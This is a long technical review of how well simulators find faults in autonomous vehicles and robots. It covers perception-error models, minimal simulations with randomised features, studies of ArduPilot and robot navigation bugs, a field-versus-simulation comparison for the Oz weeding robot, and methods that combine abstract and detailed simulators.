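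If W is the true list of objects around the car and W̃ is the list that the perception software outputs, then W̃ = W + E, where E is the error. The planner receives only W̃. A perception error model takes W from the simulator and produces a W̃ with errors similar to the real software's, without generating images or laser points. Piazzoni and colleagues cite Innes and Ramamoorthy's argument that a simulation need not be photorealistic if the planner's input contains the same distribution of errors as in reality. This condition is hard to meet because the errors have to match in when and where they occur as well as in number.

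The team had first tried the idea in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), with errors they specified by hand. To learn the errors from data, they later used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and is labelled twice a second with the true positions of surrounding objects. The team ran the sensor recordings through the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and logged the objects it detected. They then matched detected objects with labelled ones up to 10 metres apart, and counted any labelled object without a match as missed.

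Errors depend on the scene, so the researchers divided the area around the car into zones, using sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep. They also sorted objects into four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden to almost fully visible. Each combination of zone and visibility has its own small model with seven numbers. Two are the probabilities that an object detected at the last step is still detected and that a missed object becomes detected. The other five are the average and spread of the errors in distance and in angle, and the correlation between the two errors. Some combinations have few examples or none, so the fitting method pulls their values towards those of neighbouring zones, while zones with plenty of data keep values close to what their own data give.

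At each simulation step, the model looks up the zone and visibility of every object. It then samples whether the software detects the object, with a probability that depends on whether the software detected it at the previous step. If the object is detected, the model samples errors in distance and angle, shifts the object's position by those errors, and passes the result to the planner.

The dependence on the previous step makes errors persist, so two detectors with the same detection rate can differ greatly in how often they cause a dangerous delay in braking. If a detector misses a pedestrian 10 per cent of the time and each miss is independent, the chance of missing her on five particular steps in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If a second detector has the same miss rate but each miss has a 90 per cent chance of continuing to the next step, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 15.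 At ten steps a second, five misses last half a second, the same delay that caused the collision in the stopping-distance example.

### What the perception errors did to the driving

Piazzoni and colleagues built three error models from the same recordings. One used only the front camera, one used only the laser scanner, and one combined both with radar. They connected each model to real driving software, Apollo, in the open-source driving simulator SVL. They ran each model 500 times in three scenarios: a pedestrian crossing illegally, a slow car ahead, and a combination of the two. They considered any approach within one metre as serious as a collision.

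With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs. In the slow-car and combined scenarios, the figures were 61.6 and 59.0 per cent. The laser scanner and the full set of sensors had no such failures in any scenario. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it placed her so inaccurately that the planner didn't predict the collision. A test that modelled only missed detections would not have revealed this. The combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian alone because the car ahead slowed the tested car, an effect that no one could have predicted from a score for the perception software alone.

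These results are good evidence that Apollo's planner is vulnerable to poor position estimates, and they support ranking the three sensor set-ups for these scenarios. They are much weaker evidence of real collision rates. Even with a perfect error model, 500 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. The scenarios are also invented, and the tested car is a hypothetical one that combines Apollo's software with the sensors of the cars that recorded nuScenes.

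The error model adds errors only to objects that exist, so a tester would not learn whether the car brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian. The published model also doesn't distinguish types of object or weather conditions. A pedestrian in dark clothing gets the same detection probabilities as a lorry in the same zone with the same visibility, though the real error distributions probably differ a lot. The model draws new position errors at each step, so it can't keep a cyclist half a metre too far to the left for several seconds.

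Piazzoni and colleagues say that an error model is valid if the car behaves similarly whether it uses the model or the real sensors and perception software. For a model learned from real data, proper validation would require physical tests. It is easier but less effective, they say, to check that the simulated errors have the same size and distribution as the measured ones. That check can miss problems in closed-loop driving, when the tested planner takes the car into positions that the recorded human drivers avoided and where perception works worse.

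### The dispute over simulated robots

A developer who has no measurements to add to a simulator can still limit the harm done by its invented details. This idea came out of a 1990s dispute about evolutionary robotics, in which a program tests many candidate robot controllers, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of generations. Running all these tests on a physical robot takes a very long time, so researchers wanted to use simulators.

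Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because "it is very hard to simulate the actual dynamics of the real world". He also wrote that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they are supposed to measure. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quote these warnings in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They also cite a related warning that an oversimplified simulator can change the problem, so researchers may solve difficulties that real robots don't have and ignore ones that they do.

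In 1995, the three researchers tested how much the noise in a simulator matters. They measured the motors and sensors of a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, and used the measurements to build a fairly detailed simulation. They then evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek a light, with no noise, the amount observed on the real robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, transferred the controllers to the robot, and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

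Controllers evolved with the observed level of noise did best, with average marks of 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking the light. Those evolved without noise averaged 6.2 and 5.6, and those evolved with double noise averaged 6.8 and 5.4. The marks were subjective and each average covers only five controllers, so the exact differences mean little. The individual failures are more convincing. One controller evolved without noise had learned to turn by exactly 90 degrees each time, which took it safely round the simulated room indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because this controller ignored the sensors on one side, it ran into things. Another, evolved with double noise, needed the extra noise to push its weak light readings over a threshold, so on the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side.

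Adding more noise doesn't automatically make a simulator safer to rely on. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* passes on earlier advice to build simulations from measured data, add noise to sensors and movements, and calibrate them with tests on the real robot. Jakobi and his colleagues had followed much the same approach but doubted it would remain practical for robots that interact with their surroundings in more complicated ways.

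### Minimal simulations

Two years later, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a way to avoid most of the modelling. The designer models only a small set of real interactions that are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to commands and how the sensors respond to a wall. The simulation's other features are invented because the program needs some value for them, and the designer varies them so widely between trials that no controller can score well consistently by using them. The designer also varies the real interactions, but only by about as much as they think the model may be wrong. A controller that still succeeds reliably should depend only on the real interactions and tolerate errors in how the simulator represents them.

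The variation has to happen between trials. If every trial has the same kind of noise, the noise becomes another dependable feature of the simulated world that evolution can exploit, as the light-seeking controller showed.

Jakobi tested the method with a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and the robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. A real maze would have an opening behind the robot at that point, but the simulation had a solid wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so that successful controllers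 had to ignore them.

Evolving the controller took four hours of computing, where continuous trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. The controller then succeeded in all 60 real trials, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. The narrowest corridor was outside the simulated range of 13 to 23 centimetres.

In the second experiment, a robot hanging from a frame had to use vision to move towards a white triangle and away from a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi's simulator left out the lamps and specified only that a camera pixel pointing at a white shape would read 14 or 15, and one pointing at a black wall would read between 0 and 13. The way the values moved within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers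 that earlier researchers had evolved on the physical robot were about 80 per cent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

These are strong results for such crude simulators, and they count against the broadest version of Brooks's warning. But they cover two simple tasks in controlled arenas, and for each task Jakobi reports real-world trials of only one evolved network. The method also made evolution harder. For the vision task, the type of network that the earlier researchers had used never evolved to succeed reliably in the simulator, so Jakobi had to design another.

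### From designing controllers to testing them

Jakobi's argument is about producing a controller that works in reality. He explicitly counts a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably does its task, even if it behaves differently than it did in the simulation. A tester, however, needs the simulator's results for a particular system to be correct. Jakobi's argument also depends on evolution discarding controllers that rely on features that exist only in the simulation. A finished system hasn't been through that selection, and the tester has to take it as it is.

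A tester can vary the simulator's invented features and see whether the verdict changes. If a planner avoids the pedestrian whatever the colour of the road, the length of the street and the exact moment she steps out, those details are unlikely to explain the pass. If it fails only for certain values, the tester needs to investigate why. The failure may be spurious, since the planner may reasonably rely on something that is always true in reality. For example, a simulator that randomly lets pedestrians jump five metres sideways will make any planner fail, and fixing those failures would make the car needlessly cautious.

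Jakobi's distinction between variation across trials and variation within them is useful to testers too. Suppose engineers know only that the brakes slow the car at between 6 and 8 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian is standing 17.5 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 15 metres per second. If the simulator draws one value uniformly from that range for each run, and the car detects her instantly, it hits her in about one run in five. If the simulator draws a new value every tenth of a second, the values average out to about 7, so the car stops after about 16 metres and almost never hits her. Real brakes are more likely to be weak for a whole journey than for a tenth of a second, so the second design would hide a real danger.

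The protection against relying on features the simulator lacks doesn't carry over to testing a system trained elsewhere. A controller that evolved in a minimal simulator without brake lights can't have learned to rely on them, but a driving system trained on real roads may well do so. In that simulator, the driving system could react late to a car ahead and fail, although it would be safe on the road. It could also pass every simulated test and then mistake a reflection for a brake light on a real street. Randomising the features that are present tests neither behaviour, so a developer has to know which information the system uses before choosing what to leave out.

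### Matching the grounding to the use

Developers can combine these methods, as the tests of ACAS X and Apollo did, but the combined test still has the gaps of its parts. For example, a test that runs the real software with measured sensor errors still can't give a real-world failure rate if the traffic is invented.

| Kind of grounding | What is real | What it supports | How it typically fails |
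|---|---|---|---|
| Real software behind simulated sensors and motors | The code under test | Finding faults in that code | Real hardware is slower, noisier or wired differently |
| Scenarios drawn from recorded traffic | How often each situation occurs | Comparing versions and estimating failure rates in similar traffic | Traffic changes, or people respond in ways the model omits |
| Measured sensor errors added to ground-truth state | The size, place and persistence of the errors | Finding planner faults and comparing sensor set-ups; failure rates only with realistic traffic and physical validation | Phantom objects, unusual conditions and long-lasting errors are missing |
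| Randomised features | The few modelled interactions, within the range of variation | Designing robust controllers and finding reliance on invented details | The system relies on something the simulator lacks, or fails in conditions that never occur |

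## Whether abstract simulation finds known software faults

Abstract simulators should do best at finding faults, because this requires less of a simulator than ranking versions or estimating failure rates. Some researchers have tested this by running control software in an invented world and studying what went wrong. Others have taken faults that developers had already fixed and studied how much realism was needed to reproduce them. The strictest check compares simulated tests with field tests of the same software.

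### A world made from noise

Arnold and Alexander generated their maps without data from real places. Their program starts with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in video games, makes it coarser and applies a threshold to make every cell either wall or floor. It adjusts the threshold until walls cover the share of the map the tester specified. Depending on the settings, the maps look a little like caves, neighbourhoods or rocky deserts. A second program puts robots in free spaces, picks random destinations and plots a route to each. It then deletes many of the intermediate points, so the robots have to find their own way round some of the obstacles.

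The tested robot had four wheels, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a laser rangefinder covering the 180 degrees in front of it. It used smoothed nearness diagrams, an established collision-avoidance method that came with the robot software. Up to five other robots drove around with their collision avoidance switched off.

A monitoring program logged events such as collisions, and each event added penalty points to the run's score. Coming too close to another robot, for example, added 10 points plus one for every second it lasted. Arnold and Alexander ran 500 situations, which took nearly 17 hours of computing, and ranked them by score. The mean score was 61.0, and the top three runs scored 3064, 1574 and 988. In all three, the tested robot collided with another robot.

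In the highest-scoring run, the robot rounded a corner and hit another robot outside its field of view. It still couldn't detect the other robot after the impact, so it kept trying to drive forward and collided repeatedly. In the second, the two robots started very close together, on routes that ran through each other. There was room to pass, but the tested robot couldn't see enough free space, so it kept switching between passing left and right and repeatedly hit the other robot. The smoothed version of the method was meant to stop this kind of oscillation.

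In the third run, the robot detected the other one approaching and could have avoided it at full speed. But smoothed nearness diagrams slow a robot down near obstacles, which makes sense for a wall but not for something moving towards it. Suppose the robot must travel 1 metre to get clear, and the other robot will arrive in 2 seconds. At 0.8 metres per second, it gets clear in 1.25 seconds. If the controller slows it to 0.3 metres per second, it needs 3.3 seconds, and the other robot hits it.

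This collision depends only on distances, speeds and the rule for choosing a speed, so a flat map is enough to produce it. The crash at the corner happens because the sensor covers half a circle and the controller reacts only to what the sensor currently detects. Realistic scenery would have made the simulator slower without making either weakness easier to find.

The scores only roughly reflected how much a run revealed. The third run exposed a weakness in the method itself, but it scored only a third as much as the first, in which a stuck robot kept collecting penalties. The ranking still separated good runs from bad ones. Arnold and Alexander examined ten more of the top 50 runs and found accidents or other abnormal behaviour in all of them. They also checked a tenth of the 227 runs that scored below ten points, and every run they checked deserved its low score.

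Arnold and Alexander did not repeat the collisions on a physical robot. The second run could be an artefact, since the program happened to start two robots almost on top of each other, but robots that meet in a narrow passage could end up just as close. Arnold and Alexander suggested that later evaluations should count the known faults a method finds, because run scores are arbitrary.

### Faults from repair histories

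Developers record each change to their software as a commit, usually with a short note explaining it. Researchers can pick out the commits that fixed faults, work out what triggered each fault, and judge whether a simulator could have triggered it.

In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found in Simulation?*, Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and Guiochet (2017) examined whether simulation could reveal known bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an academic robot that drives over rough terrain. They extracted 33 bugs from the software's commits. Only one required high-fidelity simulation, because it was related to mechanical vibration, which their simulator left out.

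The bugs had many effects besides collisions. The researchers identified five kinds of behaviour worth checking: whether the robot does what each phase of its mission requires, whether its movements stay within limits, whether a critical event such as a collision occurs, whether the robot responds properly after reporting an error, and whether it perceives its surroundings correctly. Even when a simulator reproduces a fault, the tester may miss it if the oracle checks only for collisions.

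Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, studied a larger set of faults from the ArduPilot autopilot. They expected most of the bugs to need complicated conditions that would be impractical to simulate. A script searched about 29,000 commits and picked out 333 that looked like bug fixes in the vehicle control code. Two reviewers kept 228 of them, with a third person settling disputes.

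Only 10 of the 228 bugs needed physical hardware. Five of these were in code for specific hardware platforms, four affected the robot's lights and sounds, and one appeared only on hardware with little memory. Thirteen bugs appeared only when the autopilot was handling several events at once, and 22 needed particular surroundings, such as wind, or a person to launch a plane by throwing it. At least 183 of the 228 bugs, or 80 per cent, needed none of these conditions.

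Some of the bugs were very simple. Before a copter can take off, the operator has to arm it, which enables its motors. If an operator sent the arm command to a copter that was already armed and later disarmed it, the copter would not arm again. The command sequence arm, arm, disarm, arm triggers this bug in any weather and over any terrain. In another bug, a programmer had left out one statement that ends a block of code, so the command to release the parachute also ran the motor test code, which armed the copter without the operator's permission. Timperley and colleagues triggered both bugs in simulation, along with a third that stopped a copter from arming in one of its flight modes.

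An older study of spacecraft suggests that the proportion varies between systems. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), cited by Timperley and colleagues, examined 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA missions and found that 61.4 per cent did not depend on complex conditions such as timing, the order of operations or interaction with the environment.

### Settings and inputs matter more than scenery

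The parachute bug appears only if the autopilot is compiled with its parachute feature switched on. ArduPilot bugs depended on settings far more often than on surroundings. Of the 228 bugs, 81 needed a particular configuration: 53 depended on options chosen at compile time, 20 on parameters supplied at runtime, and 8 on both.

A tester with a perfect simulation of wind, terrain and hardware could still miss up to 81 of the bugs by always using the same configuration. A tester who tried every configuration but simulated no wind or terrain would miss at most 22 because of the unrealistic surroundings.

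Which bugs a tester can find in simulation also depends on the inputs the tester uses. An operator can control an ArduPilot vehicle with commands from a ground station, a mission programmed in advance, or the continuous signals of a hand-held radio controller. Commands from the ground station alone could trigger 106 of the bugs, just under half.

ArduPilot's own automatic tests at the time started each vehicle at fixed coordinates and sent it a fixed sequence of commands. Varying the commands and settings would probably have found more bugs than improving the simulated physics. Testers can't try every combination of settings, since 20 on/off options allow more than a million. But if a bug appears only when three of those options are set a particular way, one in eight random combinations will trigger it on average, and 20 random combinations will miss it only about 7 per cent of the time.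 A fast simulator makes it practical to run many combinations, and ArduPilot's tests ran the simulated clock at ten times normal speed.

The oracle matters as much here as it did for Mana. Only 6 of the 228 bugs crashed the program or were likely to, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved. A test that checks only whether the software keeps running would miss nearly all of the bugs.

### A weeding robot in virtual and real fields

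The Mana and ArduPilot studies began with known faults. *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020) compares simulated and field tests of software whose faults were unknown when testing began. Oz is a small robot that weeds vegetable fields. It follows the rows of plants with a laser scanner, and at the end of a row it uses two cameras to find a red stake and turn into the next row.

Its maker, the French company Naïo Technologies, already had a simulator but used it mostly to check that the robot could complete one typical mission before a field test. Naïo had doubted that a simulator so far from reality could do much more. The engineers had first modelled how the wheels grip the soil, but this took too much computing power, so they modelled the wheels as plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground. The simulator still produced laser readings and camera images, so its motion was much more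 abstract than its sensing.

Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, generated 80 random fields, each with its own weeding mission. They varied the number and spacing of the rows, the alignment of the plants, the weeds and the unevenness of the ground, and ran each mission five times. The 400 runs took about 24 hours. Naïo held five half-day test sessions in real fields and did not show the researchers the results until the final comparison.

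The robot failed in 48 per cent of the simulated runs. The field testers recorded 23 navigation failures. The two teams traced the failures to nine issues.

| Issue | Field tests | Simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns | Found (15 failures) | Found |
| Wrong guesses about direction after losing sight of the row | Found (4 failures) | Found |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found (1 failure) | Found, after the researchers added a check |
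| One red stake detected as two | Found (2 failures) | Missed |
| Errors in position caused by skidding | Found (1 failure) | Missed |
| U-turns that need more space than the robot is allowed | Missed | Found |
| Failure to detect the end of a row | Seen only after the five sessions | Suspected in two runs, cause unknown |
| Late stop after an error | Did not occur | Spurious: a bug in the simulator |
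| Excessive speed downhill | Did not occur | Spurious: no engine braking in the simulated physics |

Both kinds of test found three of the issues, the field tests alone found two, and the simulation alone found one that was real. Two more were spurious, and nobody could diagnose the last.

The U-turn issue was by far the most important. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) attributes 65 per cent of the field failures and 75 per cent of the simulated ones to it. Naïo eventually rewrote the whole U-turn function. The company's single typical mission had not revealed the problem, but random fields and missions did, in the same simulator with the same simplified physics. This is strong evidence that variety can matter more than realism.

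Waeselynck and colleagues also calculate that the issues found in simulation caused 87 per cent of the field failures. That figure is slightly high. The original oracle didn't detect poor alignment at the start of a row, and the researchers added a check for it only after learning of that failure in the field. Without that check, the share would be 19 of 23, or 83 per cent.

The figure also counts failures that shared a cause in simulation and in the field, even if the events differed. Two of the field failures happened at large gaps where many consecutive plants had failed to grow. The simulated rows had gaps of only two or three plants, too small to cause the problem, but the simulation exposed the same weakness when bumpy ground tilted the laser beams and the robot lost sight of the row. A simulator that supplied the exact positions of the plants would have missed this weakness, so the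 result supports simplifying the physics but not necessarily the sensing.

Both issues the simulation missed involve things it left out. Its wheels didn't skid realistically, and its camera images were so clean that the red stakes stood out perfectly. The researchers thought adding visual disturbances to the images could address the second problem. Simulating skidding realistically would be harder because it needs more accurate physics.

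The simulator also had an advantage over field tests, where operators standing beside the robot didn't measure exactly how far its U-turns went. The simulator recorded the robot's position throughout, so the oracle could detect when it went slightly outside its permitted area. Naïo confirmed the issue and changed the robot's conditions of use to allow more space for turning.

Spurious failures did more than waste time. The researchers switched off the speed check because the simulated robot rolled downhill too fast, and could then no longer detect a real speeding fault. The late stops came from a mistake in the simulator's code, which more realism would not have fixed. These stops are included in the 48 per cent of runs that failed, which is one reason that figure does not show how often Oz would fail in a real field.

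Repeated runs of the same test could also give different verdicts. In 23 of the 80 missions, the robot failed in some of the five runs and passed in others. A follow-up study, *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation*, examines how many runs it takes to trigger a fault. If a fault has a one-in-five chance of appearing in each run, five runs will catch it about two times in three. The tester has to weigh extra runs against using the same computing time on new fields.

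According to Waeselynck and colleagues, after the study Naïo adopted a more diverse set of tests and a lighter simulator that was easier to maintain.

### Why repaired faults are a biased sample

Developers can fix only the bugs that someone notices, and simple bugs are easier to report and fix. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why simple bugs were so common in their sample. For many of the bugs, they also couldn't tell whether developers had first found them in the field or in a simulator. A bug that developers found in a simulator is likely to be reproducible in one.

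They narrowed the sample further by excluding the code for submarines, because ArduPilot had no simulator for them. They also concentrated on the vehicle controllers, which left out the libraries that different vehicles share. The excluded code may well contain faults that are harder to simulate.

*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence that repair records are incomplete. It examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used autopilot, and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. Studying such bugs in simulation showed that the repositories under-reported how often they occurred and how serious they were. This makes percentages taken from repair histories less reliable, but it is also a success for simulation, which revealed what the records had understated.

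The ArduPilot percentages are also based largely on reading commits. Timperley and colleagues worked out from each commit what the fix did, but ran the faulty software only in some cases. For most of these bugs, the label "can be reproduced in simulation" is therefore an untested expert judgement. The two reviewers disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, and a third person settled the disagreements.

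Reproducing a known fault is also much easier than finding an unknown one. The ExoMars lander crashed in 2016, at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators recreated the circumstances in a simulator, the simulated lander crashed too. The simulator was good enough to show the failure, but the failure wasn't found in time to save the lander. Similarly, anyone who knows the four commands that stop the copter from arming again can trigger that bug at once, but a program that picks four commands at random from a list of 20 will produce that exact sequence only once in 160,000 tries on average.

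The Oz study is more convincing on this point because the researchers didn't know what faults to look for. But it covered only one robot and five field sessions. The researchers also couldn't review every failed run with Naïo, so some of the simulated failures may have had causes that nobody identified.

### Systems with learned components

Most of the software in these studies is handwritten code, and an engineer can usually trace its faults to particular lines or to a poor rule, such as slowing down near every obstacle. A neural network that fails to recognise a pedestrian may contain no incorrect line. An unusual coat or a reflection could trigger the mistake, and an abstract simulator is likely to omit such details. In the closest case from the Oz study, the robot detected one red stake as two, and the simulation missed the error.

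Fault studies of newer systems don't yet fill this gap. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that researchers often use simulation to debug driving software, but it identifies only two empirical studies of the bugs themselves. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) covers robots built around AI models. It selected bug reports partly for reproducibility, so it probably under-represents intermittent faults, which are the most likely to depend on details of the real world. The high proportions for Mana and ArduPilot therefore can't simply be applied to a car that steers with a neural network, especially since simulators can differ widely in which driving tests fail.

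## Comparisons between abstract and detailed simulators

An abstract simulator that can trigger many known faults may still give the wrong verdict on a particular scenario. Testers can check its verdicts by running the same scenarios in a detailed simulator, which is much cheaper than repeating them on a road. They can then see whether the two simulators agree, but not which one is right, since detailed simulators have errors too.

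### The same scenarios in both simulators

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, using two pieces of driving software. They tested Autoware Mini, a small open-source driving system, in the braking scenario and in a cut-in scenario, in which another car moves into its lane. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to reach a goal among several other vehicles, and failed if it came within half a metre of one or finished more than 2 metres from the goal. The detailed simulator was CARLA for Autoware Mini and BeamNG.tech for FrenetiX.

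The abstract and detailed simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these shared verdicts were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios, or about 10 of the 592.

A high overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on failures because passes are common. If a detailed simulator reports 10 failures in 100 scenarios, an abstract one that reports none still agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Leaving out the scenarios that passed in both simulators is more informative. In Sorokin and colleagues' data, the simulators disagreed in at least 21.5 per cent of scenarios and both reported a failure in 1.7 per cent. So both reported a failure in at most about 7 per cent of the scenarios where at least one did.

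A footnote in the paper gives enough detail to compare the overall agreement rates with chance. For one of the two systems, its figures imply that the software failed in 26 per cent of scenarios in one simulator and 15 per cent in the other. If those failures were independent, the simulators would agree in about 67 per cent of scenarios, but they agreed in 62 per cent. For the other system, chance alone would produce agreement in about 77 per cent, and the simulators agreed in 78 per cent. In this set of scenarios, then, the abstract simulator's results were almost no help in predicting the detailed simulator's results.

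The same footnote contradicts the paper's main text in two ways. It gives the abstract simulator's precision (the share of its failures that recur in the detailed simulator) and recall (the share of the detailed simulator's failures that it also reports). These are 6.5 and 11.3 per cent for Autoware Mini, and 9.3 and 25.4 per cent for FrenetiX. Combined with the corresponding figures for passes, they reproduce the stated agreement rates only if the two systems' names are swapped. They also imply that spurious failures outnumbered missed ones, by nearly 2 to 1 for one system and more than 3 to 1 for the other, whereas the main text says missed failures were substantially more frequent.

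Swapping the names would fix the first contradiction but not the second. Without a corrected version, the comparison can't show which kind of error was more common. The calculation about chance holds either way, because swapping spurious and missed failures only swaps the two simulators' failure rates.

### Searching for failures

Sorokin and colleagues also used a program to search for failures. The program starts with a small set of scenarios, keeps those that bring the car closest to failing, then alters and recombines them. They gave each method the same time per search, which was about 3 hours for braking, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for FrenetiX. They counted a failure only if it occurred in the detailed simulator. The table gives averages over six searches.

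| | Abstract simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion's learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 17 failures in 663 tests | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
| FrenetiX | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

The abstract simulator ran nearly twice as many braking tests as the detailed one but led to less than a quarter as many confirmed failures. In the cut-in scenario, six searches using the abstract simulator ran a total of 3,675 tests without finding a confirmed failure.

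A likely reason is that the search moves towards whatever looks dangerous in the simulator it uses. If the dangerous scenarios lie elsewhere in the detailed simulator, running more tests takes the search further in the wrong direction. The controllers that exploited the noise in Jakobi's early simulations had a similar problem. The oracle also makes these tests sensitive to small errors. In the cut-in scenario, a run fails if the car is less than half a second from a collision. If the gap is closing at 4 metres per second, half a second is 2 metres, so a 30-centimetre error in a car's position can change the verdict when the gap is close to 2 metres.

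These results are consistent with the ArduPilot study. A copter that fails to arm after four commands will fail whatever physics the simulator uses, but whether a car stops 0.9 or 1.1 metres from a pedestrian depends on exactly how the simulator models braking.

### Predicting when the simulators will agree

Sorokin and colleagues' method, SimFusion, uses the abstract simulator only where a classifier predicts that the detailed one would give the same verdict. To train the classifier, the researchers ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and labelled each scenario "agree" or "disagree". The classifier predicts this label from the numbers that define the scenario, of which there are three for Braking and ten for FrenetiX.

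For braking, the best classifier looked up the seven labelled scenarios most similar to a new one. During a search, a new scenario ran in the abstract simulator if the estimated chance that the two simulators would agree was at least 0.8, and in the detailed simulator otherwise. If the seven neighbours count equally, the simulators must have agreed on at least six of them to reach that threshold. The researchers reran every failure from the abstract simulator in the detailed one before counting it.

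In the braking searches, about 59 per cent of SimFusion's tests ran in the detailed simulator. Across all three scenarios, SimFusion used 31 per cent fewer detailed runs than the detailed-only searches.

The training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours to collect. Sorokin and colleagues divide this time across six searches, which raises the average time per confirmed braking failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If a tester runs only one three-hour search, adding all 7.4 hours gives about 152 seconds per failure, slightly worse than the 142 seconds of the detailed simulator alone. With two searches, the average falls below 142 seconds.

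It is less clear how much the classifier contributes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for braking and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If the score counts agreement as the positive class, a program that always answered "agree" would get about 0.88 at Autoware Mini's overall agreement rate and 0.77 at FrenetiX's. But for FrenetiX, at least, 74 per cent of the scenarios the classifier labelled "agree" did agree, compared with 62 per cent of all scenarios.

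Sorokin and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a random choice between the simulators. SimFusion found 17 per cent more failures than this random mixture for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX. It found 44 failures for FrenetiX, so the random mixture found about 36, more than twice the 16 that the detailed simulator found alone. Most of the improvement for FrenetiX therefore seems to have come from mixing the simulators, although the researchers conclude that the gains come from the learned choice and not simply from having two simulators.

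The failure counts also exaggerate the advantage, because a search can find nearly the same failure many times. When the researchers grouped similar braking failures together, SimFusion had found failures in 94 per cent of the groups, the detailed simulator in 60 per cent and the abstract simulator in 23 per cent. SimFusion's lead over the detailed simulator is much smaller on this measure than in the failure counts (247 to 76), but still useful for finding different faults. SimFusion's failures were also spread less evenly over the groups.

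SimFusion still misses failures. When the researchers took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the abstract simulator and ran them in the detailed one for the first time, 20 per cent failed in the braking scenario and 16 per cent failed for FrenetiX. These misses are tolerable in a search for faults, which will usually find other examples, but they mean that SimFusion's abstract passes cannot be used as evidence that the car is safe in those scenarios.

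### Abstract failures as starting points

A failure found in an abstract simulator can be useful even if it doesn't recur exactly in a detailed one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) use such a failure to guide the search in a detailed simulator. A learning program controls the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and earns a higher score for more likely collisions. It first trains in an abstract simulator until it causes a collision. The search in the detailed simulator then works backwards through a recording of that run.

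The program follows the recording until ten steps before the end and takes over from there. The car and the pedestrian are already close together, so it doesn't need to learn much to make them collide. Once it succeeds, it starts four steps earlier and learns again, repeating this until it can cause a collision from the beginning of the run. Because it can depart from the recording, it can find a failure in the detailed simulator that resembles the abstract one without matching it exactly.

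If the program can't cause a collision from one starting point within a set number of training rounds, it moves to an earlier point in the run and tries again. After five such moves in a row, it discards the abstract failure as spurious. The search usually takes little computation because the first attempts cover only the last moments of the run. But a similar failure may exist even if the program doesn't find one.

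Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The table shows how many steps in the detailed simulator it took to find a collision.

| What the abstract simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, guided search | Abstract steps needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds, not 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
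| All values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The largest simplification gave the largest saving. But in the other three cases, the guided search took more steps in total than the direct one, so it saves time only if abstract steps run much faster than detailed ones, as they often do. In another trial with DriveSim, a detailed simulator from NVIDIA, the guided search found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that pace, a direct search of 135,000 steps would take two weeks.

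Starting the detailed search with what the program had already learned in the abstract simulator sometimes helped even more, cutting the search in the rounding case to 2,840 steps. In other trials, starting this way prevented the program from finding any failure, probably because it no longer varied its actions enough to explore.

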